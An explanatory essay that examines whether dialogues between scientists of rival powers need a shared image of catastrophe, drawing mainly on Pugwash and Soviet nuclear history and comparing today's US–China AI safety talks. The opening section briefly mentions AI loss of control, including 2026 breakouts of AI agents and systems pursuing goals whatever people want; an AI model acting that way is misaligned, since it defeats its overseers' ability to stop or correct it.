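# Do scientist dialogues between rival powers need a shared image of catastrophe?

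## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

A scientist dialogue is a series of meetings at which scientists from rival states discuss, outside formal negotiation, a danger or problem that concerns both sides. The best-known one began in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where scientists from East and West met to talk about nuclear weapons. Chinese and Western computer scientists have held a similar series on artificial intelligence since 2023. The scientists at Pugwash could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which atomic bombs had destroyed twelve years earlier, whereas AI experts who fear a catastrophe mostly point to arguments, laboratory tests, and incidents that did limited damage. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026), published on the eve of an American–Chinese summit, lists such incidents, including the 2026 breakouts of AI agents. *‘Godfather’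 of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a forecast of disaster by Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI.

Some people conclude that scientist dialogues between rival powers need a shared image of catastrophe, and that talks on AI will stay weak until one exists. That conclusion combines several claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

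The Pugwash conferences, named after the village, grew out of a manifesto that Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued in 1955. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits the conferences with influence on several arms treaties and notes that they won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts or former officials Track II, and talks between governments Track I. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Track II lets people discuss security questions that would get stuck among other disputes in Track I. The AI series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, deals largely with loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop or correct them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Gardels quotes in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*,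 describes a system so capable that it achieves its objectives whether or not people want them achieved. He worries about outcomes ranging from cyberattacks on infrastructure to human extinction. The most extreme outcomes usually involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

### A short chronology, 1945–1987

- August 1945: American bombs destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Four months later, as RSIS (2023), a Singapore research school, recounts, the physicist Alvin Weinberg asks a US Senate committee for nuclear regulation.
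- 1946: The United States presents the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. It would give up its bombs, an international body would control atomic energy, and no state could veto decisions on atomic matters, in the summary that the campaign group ControlAI gives in *Cold War to Code War*. The Soviet Union rejects it.
- August 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- 1952–1954: Both powers move on to thermonuclear weapons. In March 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickens the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.
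- December 1953: President Eisenhower proposes "Atoms for Peace", a plan to spread civilian nuclear technology. It leads to a huge scientific conference in Geneva in 1955 and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957.
- July 1957: The first Pugwash conference meets.
- October 1962: The Cuban Missile Crisis brings the superpowers close to nuclear war. They sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty the next summer.
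- 1968: States begin to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which takes force in 1970. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, counts about 25 years from the arrival of the bomb to this point.
- 1972: The superpowers limit missile defences and long-range missiles. States also sign a ban on biological weapons.
- 1983: American scientists publish the hypothesis of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the Earth.
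- 1986–1987: A reactor explodes at Chernobyl. The next year Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty, which abolishes a whole class of missiles.

### What counts as a shared image

Two sides have a shared image of catastrophe when they hold a vivid, concrete idea of a disaster, recognise it as the same idea, and each see themselves among the victims. A real case can easily meet two of these conditions but not the third.

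From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares this period with the present American lead in AI.) Officials in Washington and Moscow more or less shared a vivid image of a city burnt out by an atomic bomb, but that disaster threatened only the Soviet Union.

The AI scientists who met in Venice in 2024 had roughly the opposite problem. Chinese and Western members both signed a statement that loss of human control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", as Gardels records. But the statement describes no event that a reader could picture.

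Two people may also mean different things by "AI catastrophe." McNamara expected it to be very hard to agree on which of AI's many dangers to put first, because AI affects all of society while nuclear weapons are a matter of military security. AI researchers disagree about priorities even apart from national rivalry. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) worry that their colleagues' attention to superintelligence may leave the nearer problem of military AI poorly addressed.

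General statements about Cold War fear don't show whether a Soviet and an American physicist sitting at the same table in 1957 shared an image of catastrophe in this sense. The Global Governance Forum (2024), for example, is surely right that the public and political elites have linked nuclear weapons with the end of civilisation since 1945, and Kissinger and Allison, in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, recall the fear of a third world war in the decades that followed. But people can share such fears and still have different disasters in mind.

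### Three versions of "need"

One version of the claim is that scientists from rival states will not start meeting unless they share an image of catastrophe. This can be tested by looking at who proposed the first meeting, what reasons the organisers gave in their letters, and what had just happened in the world.

In the staying version, scientists may start a dialogue for any reason, such as an old friendship or a donor's enthusiasm, but they will drift apart without a shared image of catastrophe. Testing this requires later records that show whether members kept coming after the fear had faded or after one side had begun to dispute it.

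In the policy version of the claim, governments will ignore the scientists unless ministers and voters also share the image of catastrophe. This version is much harder to test. Minutes of meetings are of little use, because a historian has to trace an idea from the conference room into a government's decision and then show that the decision would have been different without it. For example, Gardels lists the Partial Test Ban Treaty among Pugwash's successes, but the superpowers signed it ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had given both governments their own reasons to sign.

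Most writing on the subject seems to be about policy. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* argues in general terms that governance often follows when people perceive an extreme risk, and that fear of nuclear catastrophe built public support for arms control. This may well be true, but it concerns voters and treaties, not a physicist's reasons for travelling to Nova Scotia to meet scientists from a rival power.

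"Need" also has a logical meaning. A petrol engine needs fuel, so fuel is a necessary condition for its running, and one engine that ran on an empty tank would refute that. Fuel is not a sufficient condition, meaning one that always brings the outcome about, because a full tank doesn't start the car. Likewise, a single clear case of rivals' scientists meeting repeatedly without a shared image of catastrophe would refute the starting version of the claim. A period in which both sides held the image and no dialogue began would show only that the image is not sufficient. The twelve years between Hiroshima and Pugwash therefore don't refute the claim, and can show at most that an image does not produce talks by itself.

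Even if a shared image of catastrophe is not necessary, two weaker possibilities remain. The image might make talks more likely or help them go better. No single counterexample can refute this, so testing it requires comparing many cases or running experiments. Or the talks might partly produce the image, if scientists arrive with a vague dread and leave with a specific picture that they worked out together. Testing this requires checking whether that picture formed before or after the talks began. Both could be true of the same dialogue at different times.

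Any test on the nuclear record has two built-in weaknesses. The first is that there has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it without Hiroshima. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports this concern from several of them. The second is that vivid images of catastrophe and an interest in talking tend to occur together. A state that its rival can destroy has a reason to talk whether or not anyone in it vividly pictures the destruction. Cases where both the image and the threat are present therefore can't show which one led to talks. The informative cases are those with a vivid image but no mutual threat, or a mutual threat but no vivid image.

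### The case for the claim

Chesterman (2021), a legal scholar in Singapore, probably gives the strongest scholarly statement of the claim. He proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, then explained why states might not create it. When Eisenhower spoke to the United Nations in 1953, Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still feeling the effects of the atomic bombs. Chesterman wrote that AI had produced no "comparably visceral evidence" of its destructive power, and he expected meaningful global regulation to be difficult without a threat of that kind. He also drew a parallel with the UN Security Council, which has powers that the League of Nations lacked, partly because governments worked out the UN Charter before the Second World War had ended, while cities were still under bombardment.

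Others make the same contrast. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, writes that the wartime use of atomic weapons made their risks clear to everyone, while experts still debate whether, when and how AI would threaten global security. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, write that deep fear of nuclear war was a key motive for both the IAEA and the NPT. In June 2023 they saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, a claim that is now more dated than their historical one.

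All of this is about agencies and treaties. The closest argument about talks themselves comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, which says that Washington and Beijing now need a conversation in which both accept that the most extreme AI risks are real and that managing them is in both countries' interest. Carnegie's analysts say such a conversation used to be impossible, which suggests that the two sides must agree about the danger before they can talk. They also think that recognition of the danger is no longer limited to one side. But two governments can agree that a risk is real without either having a picture of it, so Carnegie's condition is weaker than a shared image. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from the NUS Asia Research Institute, offers a "shared instinct for self-preservation" as a possible basis for cooperation, and that too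 is weaker than a shared image.

A blunter, informal version of the claim is that the world may need an "AI Hiroshima". On this argument, everyone knew by the start of the Cold War what one bomb does to a city. That made leaders less willing to order another such attack, so the Cold War was less likely to turn hot than if the Second World War had ended some other way. AI has had no such event, and politicians who can imagine mass unemployment do not imagine anything worse. A disaster that humanity survived might therefore improve its chances of avoiding one that it would not survive. Such a disaster would be a warning shot, a limited accident or attack that shows a larger danger is real. One can find the argument persuasive without wishing for the event, and at least one head of an AI company seems persuaded. Gardels reports that this person told Stuart Russell that governments would not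 step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and that this was the best case, since the alternative was a bigger and perhaps irreversible disaster later.

The argument has obvious weaknesses. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't show that Hiroshima prevented one. A small AI disaster could instead teach people that they can recover from such events and carry on, and a large enough one would leave nobody to learn from it. Hiroshima was a deliberate attack and Chernobyl was an accident, so they may not teach the same lesson. Meetings between scientists also play no part in the argument.

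### The case against it

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, grants that AI has nothing like the testimony of Hiroshima, but calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several protagonists of the early nuclear age believed that they could not stop the spread anyway. The first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build, and Eisenhower's proposal for it was also a bid to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the new world order. Chesterman's own account gives this objection some support. He describes the 1955 Geneva conference, with some 1,500 delegates from 38 countries, as an event of euphoria and optimism about atomic energy, whose promise drew the scientists there.

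The Baruch Plan is also good evidence that a shared image of catastrophe is not sufficient for agreement. It failed even though it came within a year of the bombings, when the image can hardly have been fresher. According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the failure to a Soviet belief that the plan would lock in American dominance, and the later success of the NPT to mutual vulnerability and a mutual interest in limiting the spread of weapons. The plan's failure doesn't show whether an image is necessary. A better historical hint on that question is that some scientists acted before there was any destruction to see. Leo Szilard tried to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb, and Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control during the war. Neither was holding a dialogue with a rival's scientists, so they are not counterexamples,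 but they do show that a calculation can be enough to make a physicist act.

The most direct challenge to the claim comes from AI. Leading Chinese and Western researchers met in England in 2023, in Beijing in 2024 and then in Venice, and agreed on a joint text each time, although no AI catastrophe had occurred. Gardels calls the Venice consensus historic, but that should be discounted a little because he co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* describes American and Chinese experts as already sharing a very general understanding of harmful uses of AI and of reasonable countermeasures. If these scientists had no image of catastrophe in common, the starting version of the claim is false. A defender can reply that they shared a borrowed image, and there is some evidence for this. One joint statement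 by Chinese and Western scientists, which Wasil quotes, opens with the Cold War and the thermonuclear catastrophe that cooperation helped to avert.

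## Why did twelve years pass between Hiroshima and the first Pugwash conference?

If a vivid idea of atomic war were enough to bring rival scientists together, they should have met in the late 1940s, because many people in the West had such an idea by the end of 1946. Early that year American atomic scientists published *One World or None*, a book of essays in which Philip Morrison, a physicist who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, imagined the same damage in Manhattan. In August the *New Yorker* gave a whole issue to John Hersey's "Hiroshima", which follows six survivors through the explosion and its aftermath. The American government had at first suppressed images of the ruined city, and Spaulding (2025), in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, credits Hersey with showing a wide audience what had happened there.

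Governments made the first attempt to act on this knowledge. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control, under which the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse: states would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out the controls afterwards. Either order required one side to trust the other, and neither did. Scientists took part in these talks. Dmitri Skobeltzyn, a Soviet pioneer of cosmic-ray research, served on the scientific advisory group from 1946 to 1948, according to *Anne Eaton on 1957 Conference* (Eaton, 1957), a letter from the hostess of the first Pugwash conference to her father. Skobeltzyn attended that conference in 1957. So Soviet and Western physicists could meet in 1946 if they came as government advisers.

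In October 1947 Leo Szilard asked the US Attorney General for permission to write to Stalin, because the Logan Act of 1799 bars private citizens from dealing with foreign governments over disputes with the United States. His letter urged Stalin to speak to the American people by radio, perhaps once a month, to set out a complete postwar settlement, and to let the American president address the Russians just as often. Szilard never received permission, so he published the text in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He complained there, in *To Stalin*, that Americans and Russians could exchange ideas only as representatives of their governments. He hinted that atomic scientists would like to help provide an unofficial channel, which is roughly what Pugwash became ten years later.

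Knowing what the bomb did made some people want to use it. On the day the letter came out, Holles (1947), an American radio newsman, reported that some Americans were arguing for a "preventative" war while only the United States had atomic bombs. They seem to have been a minority. In a Gallup poll, 62 percent wanted the government to keep seeking an understanding with the Soviets, and only 31 percent thought a settlement impossible. But the case for striking first depended on the bomb being as terrible as Hersey had shown. The Chicago scientists who answered it had to bring in another weapon, because atomic bombs alone would have devastated only other countries. They warned that while American bombs were wrecking the cities of Europe, Soviet planes might be spreading plague in the United States.

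The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 removed that difficulty, but it didn't lead to talks either. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb and later helped to found Pugwash, recalled in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* (1998) that the loss of the monopoly caused a panic in the United States and a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. From the Soviet test until Stalin's death in March 1953, both superpowers had atomic bombs and Western scientists knew what the bombs did, but no dialogue began. These three and a half years are better evidence than the full twelve that a vivid image of catastrophe is not enough to start a dialogue, though they would settle the matter only if Soviet scientists and leaders had the same idea of nuclear war as their Western counterparts.

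### From Castle Bravo to "Man's Peril"

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of five or six megatons, where one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. The actual yield was fifteen megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It exceeded the prediction largely because a form of lithium that the designers had treated as inert also fed the reaction. Radioactive dust from the explosion, known as fallout, landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One member of the crew later died.

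Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, note that scholars tend to date the turn against hydrogen bombs to the 1954 Bravo test, although the United States had already tested one in 1952. Unlike the earlier test, Bravo had victims whom newspapers could write about. This is some evidence that a concrete image helps to mobilise people, even if it is not enough on its own. The comparison is imperfect, since by 1954 the Soviet Union was building hydrogen bombs too.

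Evidence from the boat also revealed how the bomb worked. In April 1954 Rotblat explained the hydrogen bomb on a BBC television programme, following the official account. In that account, a fission explosion like the one at Hiroshima produced the heat needed to set off fusion in a second stage. By this account the bomb was "clean", because its blast and heat were a thousand times greater than at Hiroshima but its radioactivity, which comes mostly from fission, was hardly greater.

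A few months later Rotblat met Yasushi Nishiwaki, a Japanese scientist whose measurements of the radioactivity on the *Lucky Dragon* did not fit a clean bomb. Rotblat gradually concluded that there must have been a third stage, in which fast neutrons from the fusion reaction split the atoms in layers of uranium-238. This extra fission increased the radioactivity by nearly the same factor as the blast and heat. When the US Atomic Energy Commission later implied that the tests posed no health hazard, he published his analysis, although the British government tried to stop him.

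Bertrand Russell had appeared on the same television programme, and Rotblat kept him informed of this detective work. On 23 December 1954 Russell gave a radio talk, "Man's Peril", which reached an estimated seven million people, according to *Taking a Stand* (Nickerson, 2013), a study of Russell's correspondence with scientists. Russell could already imagine more destructive nuclear weapons in November 1945, when he predicted the hydrogen bomb in the House of Lords. Yet in the late 1940s he staunchly defended the Cold War policies of Western governments, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. He began to organise scientists from both blocs only after he had learnt about the fallout, by which time both sides were testing hydrogen bombs and Stalin was dead.

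Russell's broadcast "Man's Peril" drew agreement and many letters, but it did not call for a conference of scientists. Russell suggested that neutral countries appoint a commission to study the effects of nuclear war. In January 1955 the physicist Max Born wrote to him that the broadcast had been only a general warning and that physicists ought to suggest something more positive. Born proposed a statement by Nobel laureates. The idea of a conference came from Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and communist. Russell was not keen at first, and Nickerson attributes the eventual call for a conference to Joliot-Curie's insistence.

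### What the Manifesto describes

Einstein signed Russell's draft in April 1955, days before his death, and Russell read the final text to reporters in London on 9 July. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) ask scientists to meet, then tell them what to fear. They argue, in effect, that Hiroshima is the wrong thing to picture, complaining that the public still thinks about the destruction of cities when that would be "one of the minor disasters" of a war with hydrogen bombs. If everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, they write, the world might recover within a few centuries.

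The Russell-Einstein Manifesto warned that the world might not recover from radioactive dust. A bomb could now be 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. If it exploded near the ground or under water, it would send radioactive particles into the upper air, and they would sink back slowly as dust or rain. Such dust had already fallen on Japanese fishermen. If many such bombs went off, a minority would die at once and the rest would suffer "a slow torture of disease and disintegration".

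This comes much closer than the ruins of Hiroshima to a shared image of catastrophe, because the disaster affects every side. It was also new. Someone who believes that a shared image is sufficient could therefore count from March 1954 instead of August 1945, which would shorten the delay they have to explain from twelve years to a little over three.

Russell did not claim to know how likely any of this was. Nobody knew how widely the particles might spread, though the best authorities agreed that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly" end the human race. None of them called the worst outcome certain, but they said that nobody could be sure it would not happen. Russell added, without citing a survey, that experts' opinions seemed to depend on their knowledge rather than their politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". He also thought that most people had not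 really taken in the danger, because "mankind" felt vague to them and they could hardly imagine that their own children and grandchildren might die.

The wording had to be acceptable to both communists and anti-communists. The text praises neither side when it describes the Cold War as a struggle "between Communism and anti-Communism", and its list of doomed cities includes one from each bloc. It includes a promise to avoid any word that might appeal to one group more than another, and it addresses readers as members of the human species. Even so, Joliot-Curie asked for changes that Russell would not accept, and had to send his deputy to London to finish the negotiation.

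Three footnotes record the remaining disagreements. Joliot-Curie wanted to add "as a means of settling differences between States" to the question of whether mankind will renounce war, presumably to leave room for revolutions and wars of liberation. He also specified that everyone must agree to any limits on national sovereignty and benefit from them. Hermann Muller, an American geneticist, wanted any general reduction of armaments to be balanced and to cover all weapons, which may have been a precaution against a bargain in which the West gave up its bombs and the Soviet Union kept its larger army. All three footnotes concern the political remedy, and no signatory attached a reservation to the description of the danger.

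The footnotes are good evidence that a communist and an anti-communist could accept the same image in 1955, but weaker evidence about rival states. Russell invited several scientists from the Soviet Union and China to sign, but none did. The only signatory from a communist country was Leopold Infeld of Poland.

### Why the scientists could meet in 1957

Rotblat had a simpler explanation for the long wait, which was that British and American scientists had hardly any contact with scientists behind the Iron Curtain while Stalin lived. They had already been writing to each other about an international conference before Russell took up the idea, but they realised early on that it would be useful only if scientists from the other side came. Rotblat gave this account more than forty years later, but Szilard's complaint of 1947 supports it. Some Western scientists wanted unofficial talks well before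 the *Lucky Dragon* sailed but could not have them.

Stalin died only a year before Castle Bravo, so the dates alone can't show which event mattered more. They probably mattered in different ways. After Stalin's death, the Soviet government let its scientists travel, which made a meeting possible whatever they feared. Bravo helps to explain why the meeting was about hydrogen bombs and fallout, and why the 82-year-old Bertrand Russell was willing to spend his time on it.

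Soviet scientists had permission to attend, but they could not come and go as they liked. According to Anne Eaton, the Soviet Academy of Sciences chose the Soviet participants for Pugwash. The party included an interpreter, Vladimir Pavlichenko, who Rotblat believed had an additional assignment. At the first session, Pavlichenko added propaganda when translating a colleague's statement, until Eugene Rabinowitch, an American participant born in St Petersburg, gave the correct translation.

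Soviet permission to take part in such meetings came some time before the first Pugwash conference. In August 1955, a month after the Manifesto, a Soviet delegation attended a meeting in London at which Russell spoke. Anne Eaton had heard that it was small and unrepresentative, with more non-scientists than scientists. If one counts it as the first postwar meeting of this kind, the gap after Hiroshima was ten years. Russell and Rotblat then invited participants to a proper conference in New Delhi in December 1956. Russell cancelled it because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, although both should have made a great war easier to imagine. The organisers revived the plan in 1957, helped by an offer from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton to pay for a meeting at his house in Pugwash.

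The United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy, held in Geneva in August 1955, gave two eminent scientists a reason to stay out of Russell's project that spring, according to their letters to him. Niels Bohr worried that a joint declaration might spoil the effect of Geneva, where scientists from many countries would hold open discussions for the first time. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha expected new information about radiation to come out of the conference, and gave this as one reason for not signing. Geneva is sometimes credited with opening the way for Pugwash, and it may have helped later by making contact between Eastern and Western physicists seem normal.

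Other refusals are more informative about the power of an image, because they are good evidence that someone can firmly hold the image of catastrophe and still decline the invitation. Bohr told Russell that the perils were "now common knowledge" and asked what a declaration could add. Lord Adrian, a British physiologist, wrote that the known risks of a hydrogen-bomb war were enough to bring back the dark ages, and that the world did not need scientists to point this out. Harold Urey, an American chemist who had worked on the bomb, also thought that the Manifesto repeated what everyone knew. Bohr and Urey cited the familiarity of the danger as a reason for doing nothing new, and Adrian came close to doing so.

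Fear of being associated with communists kept others away. Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, did not want his name beside those of communists. Muller signed, but would not organise the American participants because he expected Americans to suspect anyone who met delegates from communist countries. The organisers sent 64 invitations to Pugwash; 30 scientists accepted and 22 came. Many of those who declined said they had previous engagements, so the total is only weak evidence that fear kept them away. But Rotblat wrote to Russell that April that the poor response worried him more than the money.

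In the Pugwash Conference's *Statement* (1957), the participants explained why they could meet. They cited a general belief that nuclear war would be a universal disaster, a recognition that each side could now inflict any amount of destruction on the other, and "certain political developments". They had good reason to be vague about the politics in a public text. Their combination of the shared image of catastrophe, the mutual threat and the politics fits the record better than any one of them alone.

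### The fallout estimate

Rotblat thought the first Pugwash conference would probably break up in disagreement, but it ran from 7 to 10 July 1957 and ended with a joint statement. He credited this mainly to the participants being scientists who knew one another's work and trusted one another's scientific integrity. Kraft and Sachse are more sceptical. They call the ideal of science above politics a myth that Pugwash could not do without, and they point out that national loyalties were present throughout.

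The participants divided into three committees. The committee on the control of nuclear weapons concluded that a completely reliable control system was no longer possible, and suggested promptly suspending bomb tests as a first step. The committee on the responsibilities of scientists agreed on eleven common beliefs, including that science develops best without outside dogma, which was a bold position for three Soviet academicians to endorse. The committee on radiation hazards produced a numerical estimate.

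Most of its estimate concerned strontium-90, a fission product. The Federation of American Scientists explained that explosions create a good deal of it, that it has a half-life of 28 years, and that the body handles it much like calcium. It therefore settles in the bones and irradiates the marrow for years. The committee assumed that leukemia and bone cancer increase in proportion to the radiation dose, however small. On that assumption, even a tiny exposure matters if enough people receive it, because the small risks add up across the world's population.

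The committee estimated that the tests of the previous six years would raise the incidence of the two diseases by about 1 percent over the next few decades. Around ten million people would develop them anyway over thirty years, which gives:

0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 additional cases

The committee warned that the true number might be several times larger or smaller. Nobody would be able to tell which patients had cancer because of fallout. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose. If there is a dose below which radiation causes no cancer, and fallout stays below it, the estimate falls to zero. The committee also expected fallout to cause serious genetic injury to about as many people, spread over many generations.

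Harm on this scale would not end the world. The committee pointed out that in countries with advanced medicine the average person received considerably more radiation from X-rays than from fallout. But X-rays benefit the people who have them, whereas fallout reached citizens of every country whether or not they or their governments had approved of the tests.

The scientists then wrote that their estimates for testing had allowed them to examine the consequences of war more closely. They concluded that the radiation hazards of war would be thousands of times greater than those of testing. Hundreds of millions of people would die at once in the warring countries. If the bombs were "dirty", hundreds of millions more would die later from local fallout, and even countries that no bomb had hit might suffer. The committee's report does not show the calculations behind this conclusion, which the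 scientists said "cannot be disputed".

The Pugwash Conference's *Disarmament* (1957), a paper for the same conference, also treats the risk of war numerically, which doesn't require picturing a burning city. It takes the chance of nuclear war before a stable peace to be proportional to the probability of war at any given time multiplied by the length of the wait, or more exactly to the integral of that probability over time. If the risk is 1 percent a year and peace is twenty years away, the total risk is about 18 percent. Halving either the yearly risk or the wait reduces the total to just under 10 percent.

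The scientists probably came to Nova Scotia because of the image of war on which their invitation rested, and nobody at Pugwash seems to have challenged that image. But the first thing they agreed on after initially differing was a calculation of the hazard from test fallout. Rotblat recalled that Western and Soviet scientists at first appeared to disagree about the size of the hazard, then found that they had merely approached it differently, and quickly agreed on a text. Anne Eaton, writing two days after the conference closed, also mentioned differences between East and West over radiation, and some anxious moments. It helped that scientists in Britain, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union had made separate calculations with similar results.

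Fallout was a politically contested subject. The American and British governments were keen on testing and tended to dismiss the health risks, and the fiercest argument about fallout was among Western scientists. Szilard refused to sign the Pugwash Conference statement because, as he told colleagues in a letter now filed with it, the text argued for an end to tests in a "somewhat misleading" way. He still called the meeting a very important experiment.

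Even in Japan, the physicist Sin-itiro Tomonaga told the participants, resentment over Hiroshima was weaker than fear of radioactivity from further tests. For the laypeople present, the calculation made the image of catastrophe more vivid. Anne Eaton wrote that it was one thing to read that humanity's existence was in doubt and quite another to see it worked out on a blackboard. Cyrus Eaton had already told a newspaper in 1956 that humanity stood a very good chance of exterminating itself. By Rotblat's account, what Eaton heard at Pugwash still shook him profoundly, and he went on to campaign so energetically for better relations with the Soviet Union that the American scientists publicly distanced themselves from him.

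## Did Soviet and Chinese participants share the Western image of nuclear war?

The Soviet and Chinese scientists at the 1957 conference offered no alternative to the Western image of nuclear war. But their governments had chosen them, so this is weak evidence of what they believed. Better evidence comes from what Soviet physicists wrote for their own leaders and what those leaders told one another in private.

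### The Soviet physicists' warning

In March 1954 four senior scientists of the Soviet bomb project, including Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director since 1943, drafted an article on the danger of atomic war. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok quote the draft at length in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994). The scientists wrote that fusion allowed designers to increase a bomb's energy almost without limit, and that there was practically no defence against such a weapon. One bomb could already destroy every house within 10 to 15 kilometres. Wind would spread radioactive substances around the world, and they would fall with rain, snow and dust. Within a few years the stockpiles would be large enough to make life impossible everywhere, and about a hundred hydrogen bombs would have the same effect. They concluded that mankind faced "the termination of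 all life on Earth".

This is essentially the image in the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which appeared more than a year later. The Soviet version is almost certainly exaggerated, and it goes further than Russell, who wrote only that a war might quite possibly end the human race. The two images are alike because both came from the same American accident. Kurchatov and his colleagues cited the *Lucky Dragon*, as Russell's circle did, and they knew what the Americans had announced about their tests.

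The draft was meant for publication as a reply to Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal, and its authors argued that civilian power stations would produce plutonium for dozens of bombs. Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister in charge of the nuclear project, sent it to Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, on 1 April. He suggested publishing it under the names of scientists who were well known abroad and did not work on weapons. The draft proposed a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy, which was close to what Soviet diplomats had demanded since 1946. It departed from the official line only in describing the danger, which seems to be why the leadership vetoed publication. Smirnov and Zubok presume that the veto came from Khrushchev, the foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov, or both.

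### "The end of world civilization"

Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, had by then said nearly the same thing in public. In an election speech on 12 March 1954, he declared that war between the Soviet Union and the United States would mean the end of world civilisation. Smirnov and Zubok think Malyshev or Kurchatov had probably told him of the physicists' argument. This is plausible but unproven. The scientists did not finish their draft until the end of the month, and news of the evacuations around the Bravo test had broken the day before Malenkov spoke.

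TIME's report on Malenkov's speech, *The Cold War*, described the idea as news to the Russians. It said their leaders had told them for years that a new war would destroy capitalism, and had kept them ignorant of the horrors of atomic warfare. An American magazine in 1954 was hardly a neutral source on Soviet censorship, but the veto on Kurchatov's article is consistent with its account. So is the speech that another Soviet leader, Anastas Mikoyan, gave on the same day as Malenkov's, which mentioned hydrogen bombs only as a means of deterring aggressors.

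Khrushchev and Molotov criticised Malenkov at a Central Committee meeting in April, and he soon had to retract, announcing that any atomic attack by the West would end in the collapse of the capitalist system. They raised the speech again when they removed him from office the following winter. Khrushchev told the Central Committee on 31 January 1955 that Malenkov had defended himself by saying his colleagues had seen the speech in advance. At the same meeting, according to the transcript, the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), Molotov complained that the error was spreading. He said that Palmiro Togliatti, the leader of the Italian communists, had just repeated it in print, and that Frédéric Joliot-Curie had written "goddamn gibberish" about the destruction of humankind, which the leadership had hesitated to publish but then published to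 spare him embarrassment. That same winter, Joliot-Curie was urging Russell to call a conference of scientists.

Eight days later Khrushchev explained the decision to the party's members in the Supreme Soviet. According to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955), he told them that a war would lead to "the end of capitalism" and an expansion of Soviet borders. He also read out the Central Committee's decree, which called Malenkov's statement "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". According to the decree, the statement would make people passive and so help imperialists who were counting on atomic blackmail.

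Khrushchev and Molotov were worried about morale and made no argument about physics. Molotov asked why they should build socialism at all if everyone was going to die, and thought it would be better to hand out coffins straight away. Neither man estimated how many people would survive a nuclear war, and Molotov said outright that no science could justify what Malenkov had said.

It is hard to tell how much of this Khrushchev believed. The decree also blamed Malenkov for his friendship with the executed police chief Lavrenti Beria, for the state of Soviet farming and for favouring light industry, so the remark about civilisation may have been just another pretext for attacking him. Khrushchev's conduct over the next year suggests that it was.

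### From Geneva to the 1956 congress

In July 1955, days after Russell published the Manifesto, Eisenhower talked privately with Marshal Georgi Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, at the great-power summit in Geneva. The previous autumn Zhukov had supervised an exercise in which a plane dropped a 20-kiloton atomic bomb and 44,000 soldiers then fought a mock battle at the site. Eisenhower said that even scientists did not know what would happen if 200 hydrogen bombs exploded in a month and conditions favoured the spread of atomic dust. Zhukov replied that if the United States dropped 300 or 400 bombs on the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union answered in kind, one could imagine what would happen to the atmosphere.

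This conversation is probably the best early evidence of a fully shared image, because each man described the same disaster, heard the other describe it, and counted his own country among the victims. Smirnov and Zubok have no doubt that Zhukov spoke with Khrushchev's consent. If so, the Soviet leadership's position had changed a great deal since January.

In February 1956 the Soviet Communist Party's Twentieth Congress replaced the doctrine that a new world war was inevitable with one of lasting "peaceful coexistence". The new doctrine did not settle whether anyone could win such a war, and soldiers continued to disagree about that.

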